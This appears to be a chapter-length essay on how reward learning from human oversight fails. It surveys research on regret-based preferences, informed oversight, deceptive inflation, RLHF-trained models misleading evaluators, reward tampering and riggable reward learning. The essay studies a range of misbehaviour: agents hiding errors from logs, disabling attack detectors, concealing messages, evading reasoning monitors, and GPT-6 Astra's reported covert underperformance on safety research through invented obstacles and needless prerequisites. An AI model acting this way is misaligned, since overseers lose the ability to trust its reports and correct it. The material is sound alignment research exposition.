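Comparisons also have to be interpreted. When Christiano and his co-authors trained reward models on people's choices between pairs of short clips, they assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) challenge this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* with an example of two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, but most people would surely prefer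 the second.

Knox and his co-authors propose that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best ones:

regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)] = −Σ A*(sₜ, aₜ)

The star means that the agent acts optimally afterwards. The chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(regret₁ − regret₂))

In the researchers' grid-world experiments, the regret-based model predicted people's choices better than total reward did, and agents trained with it tended to behave more as people wanted. The researchers also proved that, with unlimited data, preferences based on regret identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Preferences based on total reward don't always do this. For example, if every clip shows a single action, you can't tell from them how the person weighs that action against its later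 effects.

A* is a stable function, unlike the advantage that COACH uses, because it compares each action with the best one rather than with the agent's current behaviour. This favours claim 4, but only for overseers who can recognise the best decision. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this condition will hold less well where people have less expertise.

Developers who train on such preferences may still mistake A* for a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this mistake is harmless if A* is learned perfectly. The best action in every state scores zero and all others score less, so an agent can reach the highest possible total, zero, only by always choosing a best action. In the corridor example, if the trainer subtracts 1 from every score, a step forward earns 0 and a step back earns −1.5.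 Her ranking of the steps is the same as before, but with the best step at zero, pacing loses reward and the dog goes in.

But a learned A* has errors. Suppose the agent can wait in some state, and the estimate for waiting is 0.05 when it should be 0. Without discounting, waiting 200 times adds up to 10, so the agent may wait forever. Knox and colleagues recommend choosing the action with the highest estimate in each state instead of adding up the estimates.

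They also apply this to chatbots. Developers often train a reward model on people's preferences between replies and then treat each reply as a complete task, which in effect sets γ to zero. This is correct if the reward model's scores are advantages, but hard to justify in a long conversation if they are rewards, since a reply affects what the user writes next.

### Comparing two actions

In Christiano's example of an unreliable judgement, an overseer estimates how happy Alice will be in a year if she drinks a cup of coffee today, estimates how happy she will be if she doesn't, and subtracts. Suppose each estimate has a typical error of 10 points and the coffee changes her happiness by 0.1 points. The result of the subtraction has a typical error of about 14 points, so the overseer would need to average about 20,000 independent pairs of estimates to bring the error down to 0.1.

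He therefore suggests asking directly which action is better, and by how much. The answer is C(a, a′), which is positive if *a* is better, and swapping the actions only changes the sign:

C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a)

The hope is that the error in C depends on the difference between the two actions. If so, the error should be small for two nearly identical replies, even when it is hard to say how good either one is. A comparison also supplies its own baseline, so a nurse comparing two replies has less reason to judge either against what the agent wrote last month. The dog experiment doesn't test this, because its participants scored one step at a time.

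Comparisons do make it harder to wait for results before judging. The clinic can send a patient only one of the two replies, so the nurse has to guess what the other would have led to.

To train on C, Christiano sets up a game between two agents. One proposes *a* and receives C(a, a′), and the other proposes *a′* and receives C(a′, a). The game is zero-sum because one agent's gain is the other's loss. At equilibrium, neither agent can do better by changing its strategy alone.

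Suppose the nurse compares a thorough reply, a short one and a warm one. She finds the thorough reply better than the short one because it leaves less out. She finds the short one better than the warm one because the advice is easier to find, and the warm one better than the thorough one because the mother is frightened. The table gives C for the reply in each row against the reply in each column:

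| | Thorough | Short | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0 | +1 | −3 |
| Short | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Warm | +3 | −2 | 0 |

No reward function fits these answers. The nurse rates the thorough reply 1 above the short one and the short one 2 above the warm one, so a reward function would have to put the thorough reply 3 above the warm one. She rates it 3 below. The closest fit by least squares gives the short and warm replies equal rewards and the thorough reply 1 less. This ranks the thorough reply below the short one, contrary to her answer, and an agent trained on these rewards would never send the thorough reply.

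At the game's equilibrium, an agent sends the thorough reply with probability 1/3, the short one with probability 1/2 and the warm one with probability 1/6. Against this mixture, each reply earns zero on average:

- Thorough: 1/2 × 1 − 1/6 × 3 = 0
- Short: −1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 2 = 0
- Warm: 1/3 × 3 − 1/2 × 2 = 0

Neither agent can gain by switching. If a fourth reply told the mother not to write again and lost to each of the others by 1, it would earn −1 against the mixture, so the agent would never send it. This is the guarantee Christiano wants, that the agent won't do anything unambiguously worse than another option it could think of. Two mothers with the same letter may get different replies, but that seems acceptable when the nurse herself has no favourite.

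### A yardstick for sizes

The equilibrium depends on how strongly the nurse prefers one reply to another. If every preference had a strength of 1, the agent would send each of the three replies a third of the time. People therefore need a common unit for the strength of their preferences, particularly when the agent is unsure what the overseer values.

Christiano suggests measuring the difference between two actions against a fixed unit, such as a dollar in the user's bank account. The overseer could say how many dollars would make up for getting *a′* instead of *a*. Because an extra dollar means less to someone who is already getting many, Christiano prefers to ask what chance of replacing one action with the other is worth one dollar. If the answer is 1 in 50, the difference between the actions is 50.

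Measuring preferences in a unit whose own value is uncertain can distort decisions. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that its user values money in the usual way and prefers *a* by $10. It gives a 1% chance that the user has decided money is nearly worthless and prefers *a′* by $10,000, a large sum because each dollar now matters so little to the user. The average preference for *a* is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10,000, or about −$90, so the agent chooses *a′* because of the unlikely case. Christiano recommends using a more stable basket as the unit, such as a minute of the user's time plus 0.1% of a day's income. If several people share an agent, the choice of unit also affects whose interests count for more.

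Measuring the nurse's preferences on a common scale doesn't make them consistent. If they were measured in dollars, she would pay $1 to replace the short reply with the thorough one, $3 to replace the thorough one with the warm one, and $2 to get the short one back, spending $6 in total to end up where she started.

### What learning from comparisons requires

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) asked how much harder it is to learn from comparisons, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), than from rewards. They proved that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from comparisons with no extra interaction with its environment, provided that it tolerates small errors in its rewards.

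Their method puts a program between the algorithm and the person. The program keeps a list of all the reward functions that fit the person's answers so far. When the algorithm requests the reward for some behaviour, the program checks whether these functions roughly agree about it. If they do, it returns a reward without asking the person. If they don't, it has the person compare the behaviour with a fixed reference several times, and converts the share of comparisons the behaviour wins into a reward. The number of questions depends on how complicated the reward function is and how accurate the rewards must be, not on how long the algorithm trains. This also supports claim 2.

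The proof assumes that a true reward function exists and belongs to a known family. It also assumes a known rule σ that turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference:

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Two options with equal rewards must each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and σ must rise everywhere with a slope of at least α. Wang and colleagues show that without a known rule or a minimum slope, it can be impossible to tell which policy is best.

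Perfectly consistent answers can be a problem because they rank replies without showing how much better one is than another. Suppose a nurse always prefers an excellent reply to a decent one, and a decent one to a bad one. Her answers don't show whether she would rather have a decent reply for certain or an even chance of an excellent or a bad one. If her choice between two replies sometimes varied, how often it did would show how close they are for her.

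Under the assumption about slope, the number of questions needed can also be very large. The worst-case limit grows with 1/α², which under the usual logistic rule is about 26 if rewards never differ by more than 1, but about 485 million if they can differ by 10. A real system may need far fewer questions. Repeating a question helps only if the answers are independent, and a nurse who remembers her last answer will probably give it again.

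Wang and colleagues also deal with preferences that no reward function fits, citing experiments from 1969 in which people had circular preferences. They look for a von Neumann winner, a policy whose results people prefer at least half the time when compared with those of any other policy. Such a policy may choose at random. One always exists, as the equilibrium of a game like Christiano's, with the probability of winning in place of the strength of preference. If people judge only the final outcome, developers can find it by running two copies of a suitable learning algorithm against each other. Circular preferences are therefore a much smaller obstacle than they seem.

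A team of overseers can also have circular preferences, even when none of its members does. Suppose one nurse ranks the replies, from best to worst, as thorough, short, warm. A second ranks them short, warm, thorough, and a third ranks them warm, thorough, short. Two out of three then prefer thorough to short, two prefer short to warm, and two prefer warm to thorough. The von Neumann winner sends each reply a third of the time.

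### Raters who change

Game-based methods still need the probability of preferring one option to another to stay fixed, but real trainers vary in ways that are hard to model. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which some trainers mainly rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, some mainly punished, and some rarely did either. Experience training pets affected their style. Trainers' silence was also ambiguous, and researchers could change what it meant by giving different instructions.

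One algorithm in the survey, Advise, allows for mistakes by treating each label as evidence. If a trainer labels actions correctly with probability C, and has called an action right Δ more times than wrong, the probability that it is right is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With Δ = 2, this is 94% when C = 0.8 but only 69% when C = 0.6. The formula handles careless slips well, but it assumes that the trainer's idea of the right action stays the same.

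A drifting standard does more damage because it doesn't average out. Suppose the clinic's agent writes poor replies in January, and the nurse gives a mediocre one 0.8 because it is an improvement. By June she expects more and gives a good reply 0.6. A reward model trained on both months will score the mediocre reply higher, and more data of the same kind will only reinforce the error. The clinic could check for this by mixing some of January's replies in with June's and having her compare them.

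## What the overseer cannot know about the action

A nurse whose standards never drift can still give a bad reply a high score if she doesn't know what is wrong with it. Claim 5 is that the overseer knows enough to judge the action. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes this problem as a game between two agents. Agent A receives a situation x and produces an output y. The overseer B returns a reward B(x, y), its estimate of the output's true value U(x, y). Training teaches A to maximise B(x, y), but people want it to maximise U(x, y).

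### When maximising the score is enough

The two goals coincide if the agent can't predict the overseer's mistakes. Let I stand for everything the agent knows when it chooses. For every output y that it could produce, the condition is

E[B(x, y) | I] = E[U(x, y) | I]

The output with the highest expected score then also has the highest expected value. Arbital calls such a score an efficient estimate of U relative to A.

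A small scoring error that the agent can predict can do more harm than a larger one it can't. Suppose one reply is worth 0.7 and another 0.6. If the nurse's scores are off by 0.3 in a direction the agent can't predict, it still expects scores of 0.7 and 0.6, so it sends the better reply. But if she reliably adds 0.2 for a confident tone, and only the worse reply has one, the agent expects 0.7 and 0.8 and sends the worse reply.

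Christiano asks only for a reward that captures people's preferences "for all that the agent can tell", because a perfect reward would have to be right about things nobody knows, such as a drug's side effect that doctors will discover in ten years. If neither the nurse nor the agent suspects the side effect, a high score for recommending the drug meets the weaker standard, even though patients will suffer. The overseer can also spend far longer scoring an action than the agent spent choosing it, which gives her a chance to find out whatever the agent found out.

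The standard gets harder to meet as the agent improves, because a more capable agent can predict more of the nurse's mistakes. Training can also exploit mistakes the agent couldn't have described, for example by making it use a phrase more often because she overrates it. "What the agent can tell" therefore has to include whatever training can find by trial and error.

### The copied picture

An overseer can be smarter than the agent and still fail to meet this condition. In Christiano's example, someone asks an agent for an original picture, and it copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent had to look at only one picture, but to be sure that the result is original, the overseer has to compare it with every picture the agent might have copied. At one second each, checking ten million pictures would take 116 days. The computation that produced the picture is evidence about whether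 it is original, but the overseer may never see that computation.

Arbital has a purer example that uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. People want an output that the function produces from a string beginning with 111. The agent picks a string and applies the function once. If the rest of the string is 100 random bits, an overseer trying a billion strings a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

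In that case the agent can show her the string. Arbital's harder case is a cat picture that may contain a hidden message. Someone who knows how to decode the message can prove it is there, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. An overseer who can't tell the pictures apart has to give them all the same score, so training does nothing to discourage hidden messages. The clinic's nurse has a milder version of this problem with a reply that a patient's nine medicines are safe together. One dangerous pair would prove the reply wrong, but she has to check all 36 pairs to know it is right.

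### Actions that work for obscure reasons

Dai asked why the ignorance of Christiano's overseer should matter. If she can't see the rationale for an action, she can give it a low score. The agent would then be limited to what she understands, but AI assistance could raise that limit later.

Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that such actions may be important for behaving intelligently. An agent whose overseer gives them low ratings has to do without them. By the time assistance can explain one such action, agents will have found more sophisticated ones that it can't explain. Elsewhere he imagines an AI system that defends its particle accelerator design with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can build the accelerator and see what happens, or refuse and lose many of the things the system could do for them.

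Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't just observe that an action works and score it highly. Christiano objected that an action can look successful when it isn't, and the agent may know this when the overseer doesn't. For example, if an agent defending a computer system earns a high score whenever the owner sees no sign of an attack, it can earn that score by disabling whatever would reveal one.

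Judging an action by its results is riskier when real success is rare. Suppose one security measure in 100 stops all attacks and one in 1,000 only keeps the detector from registering them. About 9% of the measures that lead to no detected attacks are then fakes. If the attackers are better and only one measure in 10,000 stops all attacks, the share of fakes rises to about 91%. Results are therefore least trustworthy on hard tasks, where people most want the agent's help.

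Dai also proposed that the overseer ask how much she would approve of the action if she had thought of it herself. She would sometimes approve of something with bad hidden consequences, but she would make the same mistakes if she made the decisions herself. Christiano replied that people who reach a sophisticated decision by their own reasoning understand why it works, unless they were unlucky or ran a very powerful search. But he conceded that people also rely on what has worked in the past, which brings the risk back. Dai gave the example of someone with an imperfect attack detector who tries various measures, finds one that fools the detector, and keeps using it.

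Dai is right that overseers aren't the only people with this problem. But a training run can test five million security measures where a person might try five, so it will find many more ways to fool the detector. Giving unfamiliar actions low scores would reduce this risk, but Christiano points out that this policy is hard to apply because every action has some consequences people understand and many they don't.

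### Giving the overseer more information

Christiano would rather give the overseer the agent's knowledge. She needs to know only the facts the agent relies on, not understand everything it does. Linear regression, for example, fits a line to data much more easily than a person could by hand, but it probably uses no information about the data that its user lacks.

If the agent looked up the picture it copied, developers can easily tell the overseer which one it opened. But if it memorised the picture during training, the picture is somewhere in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and no record identifies it.

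Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read it. An OpenAI-led team tested whether 13 models could reshape this reasoning on request, such as by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, according to Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, is harder to monitor. OpenAI found that the model could evade monitors that read its reasoning, mostly in tests that told it to do so. The newsletter Transformer reports that it also relies less on written reasoning than its predecessors.

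Developers could also reward the agent for explaining its actions, but an explanation that reveals a flaw lowers the score. Suppose an original picture and an undetected copy each earn 0.8, while a copy with an honest explanation earns 0.1 plus a bonus b for the information. No value of b makes painting an original the agent's single best choice. If b is below 0.7, copying and keeping quiet earns just as much, and if b is above 0.7, copying and confessing earns more.

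Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, suggests letting the overseer learn from each confession. She scores an action before reading its explanation, using what she has learned from earlier explanations, and gives the bonus only for new information. The first confessed copy earns 0.8 + b. If she learned to recognise such copies from that explanation, the next one earns 0.1 and no bonus, so the agent does better to paint an original. The overseer rewards each trick about once, and her scores change as she learns, so they no longer come from the fixed function of claim 4. Saunders warns that an agent may master a trick well before it can explain it, and that the method fails if an explanation doesn't help the overseer with similar cases.

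*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* instead accepts that the overseer will seldom catch a forbidden action, and raises the penalty to compensate. If the action gains the agent 1 when she misses it, and she catches it with probability p, the penalty must exceed (1 − p)/p for the action to lose reward on average. If p is 1 in 1,000, the penalty must exceed 999. But a false alarm on one honest action in 10,000 would then reduce the average reward for honest work by about 0.1. The agent also has to learn from a penalty it almost never receives.

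In debate, a second AI system acts as an opponent that searches for flaws and earns reward by convincing the overseer that the first system is wrong. For the nine medicines, the opponent only has to name a dangerous pair, which the nurse can look up. So debate is promising where a flaw has a short proof. Christiano sees it as an extension of asking for explanations, but he leaves open whether it works. An agent may have learned a complicated pattern from its training data, and an opponent that has learned the same pattern may be unable to turn it into an argument that a person can follow.

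### A log without the errors

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what an agent learns if the overseer sees only part of what happened. The agent's behaviour produces a sequence of states s, but she sees only observations o, such as a log file. She considers which sequences could have produced o, gives each a probability P(s′ | o), and averages their true returns G(s′):

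apparent return of s = Σ P(s′ | o) G(s′)

Standard training on her preferences treats this apparent return as the true one, so the agent learns to do whatever looks best to her.

In one of their examples, an agent has to install a software package, and a person judges its work from the log. The agent can skip the package, install it normally, or install it with a command that suppresses error messages. Suppose that installation succeeds half the time and is then worth 6. A failure with a visible error is worth −4, a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to repair, and skipping is worth 0. If the log doesn't mention the package, the person thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it skipped the package. She therefore values a blank log at 0.2 × (−6), or −1.2. The averages are:

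| What the agent does | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the package | 0 | −1.2 |
| Installs it normally | 1 | 1 |
| Installs it and hides errors | 0 | 2.4 |

The agent learns to hide errors. It would learn to install the package normally only if the overseer thought the chance of a hidden failure was above two-thirds. Lang and colleagues call this fault deceptive inflation, in which an agent raises its apparent return by making the overseer overestimate its work.

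More suspicion from the overseer doesn't always help. In Lang and colleagues' second example, a successful package installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which the overseer would rather not read. If she trusts a blank log, the agent learns to skip the installation, which also leaves the log blank, and if she distrusts it, the agent learns to turn on detailed logging. Either way, it doesn't learn to install the package without detailed logging, as she wants. They call the use of detailed logging here overjustification, because the agent sacrifices real value to stop her underestimating its work.

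They prove that at least one of these two faults must appear whenever the behaviour that looks best to her isn't actually the best. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation and that her choices follow sensibly from her beliefs. Real people may do worse. In principle, someone who knew exactly how the agent behaved could score it correctly without seeing anything, by calculating its expected return.

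Developers who know what the overseer believes can correct for it. In four simulations with an artificial overseer, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that allowed for her beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because her answers hadn't fully determined the reward. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If she thinks the two cases equally likely, her answers depend only on the average of their values. A reward of 6 for each fits her answers, but so does a reward of 0 for a normal success and 12 for one with suppressed errors. More feedback of this kind would not settle which is right.

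### Working out what the overseer believed

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think in features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball, since nobody assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced a log. They describe an early experiment in which people watched a video of a simulated robot hand in front of a ball. The viewers sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball and gave it positive feedback.

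Suppose a person gives such a clip a 10, and developers know she believes that the hand is near the ball and has grasped it. She gives another clip a 1 because the hand is near the ball but plainly not holding it. If her score is the sum of the values she places on the features she believes are present, then

near + grasped = 10

near = 1

Grasping is therefore worth 9, and the first clip should have earned 1, because the hand was only near the ball. Without the second clip, developers couldn't have known how much of the 10 was for grasping. Lang and Forré prove that feedback identifies the true return if the person's beliefs vary enough between clips to separate all the combinations of features that can occur.

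Their paper is theoretical, and the method needs information that may be hard to get. Developers can see in a simulator where the hand was. But if a person accepts a faulty mathematical proof, someone has to know that she believed it was correct, and an agent trained on the corrected reward still has to tell correct proofs from faulty ones. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to represent people's beliefs without specifying each one manually, but leave testing this to future work.

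### Evaluators with a few minutes

A person can also see a whole action but lack the time or skill to judge it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether training on human feedback makes this problem worse. In one task, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct judgements and didn't tell them whether an output came from the model before or after training.

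Two reward models supplied the rewards for question-answering. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, the other from the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' judgements a lot:

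| Source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the first reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests, which these programs often passed. One such program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to find.

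Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which is good evidence that the flawed rewards were responsible. The programming result is weaker evidence about human scores, because its reward was a rule that imitated the evaluators' habits.

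The models were also small, and the time limits short. Someone with a whole afternoon would presumably catch more errors, and Christiano's overseer can take that long if she scores few enough actions. Wen and colleagues also tried to identify wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method they used was almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own model.

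### Work that could have been better

Even an overseer who understands an output completely may not know that the agent could have done better. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes how the company encountered this problem with GPT-6 Astra. The model added needless prerequisites, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself, according to the company's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. One researcher using it to study sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then progressed rapidly with a different model, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

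OpenAI's researchers measured the effect with pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, which made one task look like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme for the safety version and about 16% for the other. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

An overseer who marked only the safety version would have had no reason to suspect anything, because 10% and 16% are both low marks and either could be the model's best on a hard task. This is a particular problem for judgements based on regret, which depend on knowing the best action available.

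Reading Astra's reasoning explained only part of the gap. IT之家 reports that the gap shrank from 6 points to 5 when the researchers left out open refusals, and to 4.7 when they also left out cases where Astra explicitly decided in its reasoning to hold back secretly. It fell to 0.75 only after they left out every case with even a brief ethical doubt. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation.

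Accurate scores should reduce this problem. Completing 16% of the items scores higher than completing 10%, so training reinforces the better work if the agent sometimes produces it. Yet Astra's gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In certain tests, one of the graders from that training rated covertly reduced help above both open refusal and full work. OpenAI couldn't establish whether this grader caused the gap.

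The paired tasks exposed the problem because Astra did better work on one version than on the other. If it had held back equally on both, there would have been no gap, and OpenAI would have needed a more capable model or a skilled person to show how much of the work was possible.

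## When the agent can influence the overseer

An agent that knows more than its overseer can exploit her ignorance, but it might also change her mind or alter the score she gives. Claim 6 is that the agent can't change her mind or alter her score. The mathematics of ordinary reinforcement learning includes this assumption, because the reward is set outside the world the agent can affect. For example, a chess program has no move that changes the rule for who has won.

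Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, use the term "secure feedback assumption" for the assumption that an agent cannot corrupt the feedback it learns from. They expect it to fail in many important applications, especially where people give the feedback, because they live in the same world as the agent. Their example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. If it gets the user addicted to games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up.

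The clinic's agent could influence its scores in several ways. With access to the database, it could tamper with a score by changing a 0.1 to a 0.9. It could write replies that gradually persuade the nurse that short letters are kinder, so that she sincerely scores them higher. If it could choose who scores its work, it could send everything to the most lenient nurse. The clinic's reward model would then learn her standards, even though every score was genuine and nobody had changed their mind. Better computer security would protect the database, but it wouldn't stop the agent from persuading a nurse or choosing a lenient one.

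### When any reward may be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe the problem with a corrupt reward Markov decision process. Each state *s* has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

R̂(s) = C(s, R(s))

where C is a corruption function. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. C then returns 1 in the shower, whatever the true reward is, and leaves the rewards elsewhere unchanged.

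If C could be any function at all, no agent could learn what is worth doing. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 when it bakes a cake. Both of these worlds fit what it observes:

| | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The robot can't tell the worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Always baking loses nothing in world A but 0.8 per step in world B, and always showering does the reverse. Splitting its time equally loses 0.4 per step in each world, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller loss. Everitt and colleagues pair every possible world with a mirror image like this one to prove the general result that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

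Nobody thinks that every pattern of corruption is possible, so the theorem mainly shows that an agent needs some assumption about which rewards it can trust. Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with at most two corrupt states in which an agent trying to maximise the true reward still does almost as badly as possible. This can happen because in ordinary reinforcement learning the robot learns about the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so nothing ever contradicts the false reading.

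The robot can do better if it also gets reports on the shower from other states. If at most *q* states are corrupt and reports come from more than 2*q* states, the majority must be right. For example, if two rooms are corrupt, reports from five are enough. A single report is enough if it comes from somewhere the designers have made safe, such as their laboratory. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning can meet this condition, because a person in the laboratory can evaluate what the robot did in the shower. This gives case-by-case scoring an advantage that is separate from its cost. But the majority argument works better for faulty sensors than for faulty judgement, because a person with a mistaken view of showers will repeat it in every room.

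### Choosing whom to ask

An agent can also gain by influencing how it learns its reward function. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success is worth 10 if the child's goal is to be a banker, but only 1 if it is to be a doctor, because medicine is harder. The child knows that the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine, so the child asks the mother.

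The child asks the mother even if doing so carries a penalty of 1, because the resulting reward of 9 is still more than the 1 from asking the father. But the penalty applies under both the banker and doctor reward functions, so asking the father would have been better under either. An agent that can choose its own goal may therefore take an action that is worse than an alternative under every candidate goal.

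An agent may also avoid learning its reward function. In a grid-world version, an agent could walk one step to money or one step the other way to a stethoscope, and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. This time both parents would have said "doctor". As long as the agent asked neither, it gave each reward function a probability of one half, so it valued the money at ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it had asked, its reward would have been less than 1. It took the money without asking, although it could predict the answer. Its true reward was −0.1, because the money was worth nothing under the "doctor" reward function.

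Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the average of the reward functions it expects to learn. A process that isn't riggable can still go wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if its opponent wins instead. With or without the swap, the agent is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the average doesn't change. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

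To rule this out, the reward function has to depend only on facts the agent can't affect. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour can write it itself. Armstrong and colleagues would instead tell it to maximise the reward that somebody would have written if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent then gains nothing by writing in the envelope. In a grid world where the parents might disagree and the mother's answer was correct, this kind of agent walked further to ask her and earned an average reward of 5.0. The ordinary agent asked the father, who was nearer, and averaged 2.45 by the correct standard.

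This remedy requires designers to settle in advance whose answer counts and what would have happened without the agent. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a difficulty for Christiano, whose overseer is useful partly because she can change her scores when she notices a new trick. His biased coin stops the agent from choosing which replies the nurse scores, so it can't rig the process by hiding unfavourable ones, but the replies themselves can still change her views.

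Some changes of mind are also good. If the clinic judged its agent only by the opinions the nurse held before the agent was switched on, her later approval of a treatment that the agent had discovered and doctors had then tested would not count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose reward functions change, sometimes because of the AI system, so the same event can get different scores at different times. It compares eight natural definitions of an aligned agent and finds that each may allow undesirable influence or else makes the agent too cautious to be practical.

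### Scoring an action that nobody carried out

A case-by-case overseer can judge an action before it happens, without waiting to measure its results. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, use this to protect the score from tampering. In the simplest version, the agent describes an action, a person scores it, and the agent then carries it out. An action that tampers with the scores can't raise its own, because that score has already been given. But the agent has to wait for a person before every step.

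Decoupled approval removes the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, *a*, and asks the overseer to score the other, *k*. Training then makes *k* more or less likely according to that score and ignores *a*. As in MONA, the agent optimizes only for the current step.

Let δ(k) be the overseer's honest approval of *k*, and let c be the amount that the action carried out adds to whatever score she gives. The agent receives δ(k) + c. A standard policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters in proportion to the score times ∇log π(k), the direction that makes *k* more likely. The expected change is proportional to

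E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)]

The second term splits into a product because c depends on *a*, and the agent drew *a* and *k* independently. Its last factor is zero:

E[∇log π(k)] = Σ π(k) ∇log π(k) = Σ ∇π(k) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so no parameter change can raise all of them at once. Only the term with honest approval remains, so on average, training changes the policy exactly as it would if nobody could tamper.

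Suppose the clinic's agent either works, which the nurse scores 1, or tampers, which she scores 0. Tampering adds 10 to any score that arrives on that step. At the start, the agent chooses each action half the time. If she scores the action it carries out, work earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so training favours tampering. With decoupled approval there are four equally likely cases:

| Carried out | Asked about | Score received |
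|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 |

Questions about work now score an average of (1 + 11)/2 = 6, and questions about tampering average (0 + 10)/2 = 5. The difference is 1, the same as in the nurse's honest scores. Suppose one parameter controls the policy, and raising it makes work more likely. When the two actions are equally likely, ∇log π is +½ for work and −½ for tampering. Ordinary training then changes the parameter by an average of ½(1 × ½ − 10 × ½) = −2.25, before multiplying by the learning rate. Decoupled training changes it by an average of ¼(0.5 + 0 + 5.5 − 5) = +0.25, the same as with honest scores. However, individual decoupled updates range from −5 to +5.5, so the agent needs more data to learn.

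### Where the cancellation fails

The proof assumes that the corruption is the same whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise scores only for questions about themselves. If tampering adds 10 only when the agent asks about tampering, and the agent tampers with probability *p*, questions about tampering score 10*p* on average while questions about work score 1. Training then discourages tampering if *p* is below 10% and encourages it above that. An agent that rarely tampers at the start would be safe, and Uesato and colleagues suspect that something like this holds more generally, but leave the proof to future work.

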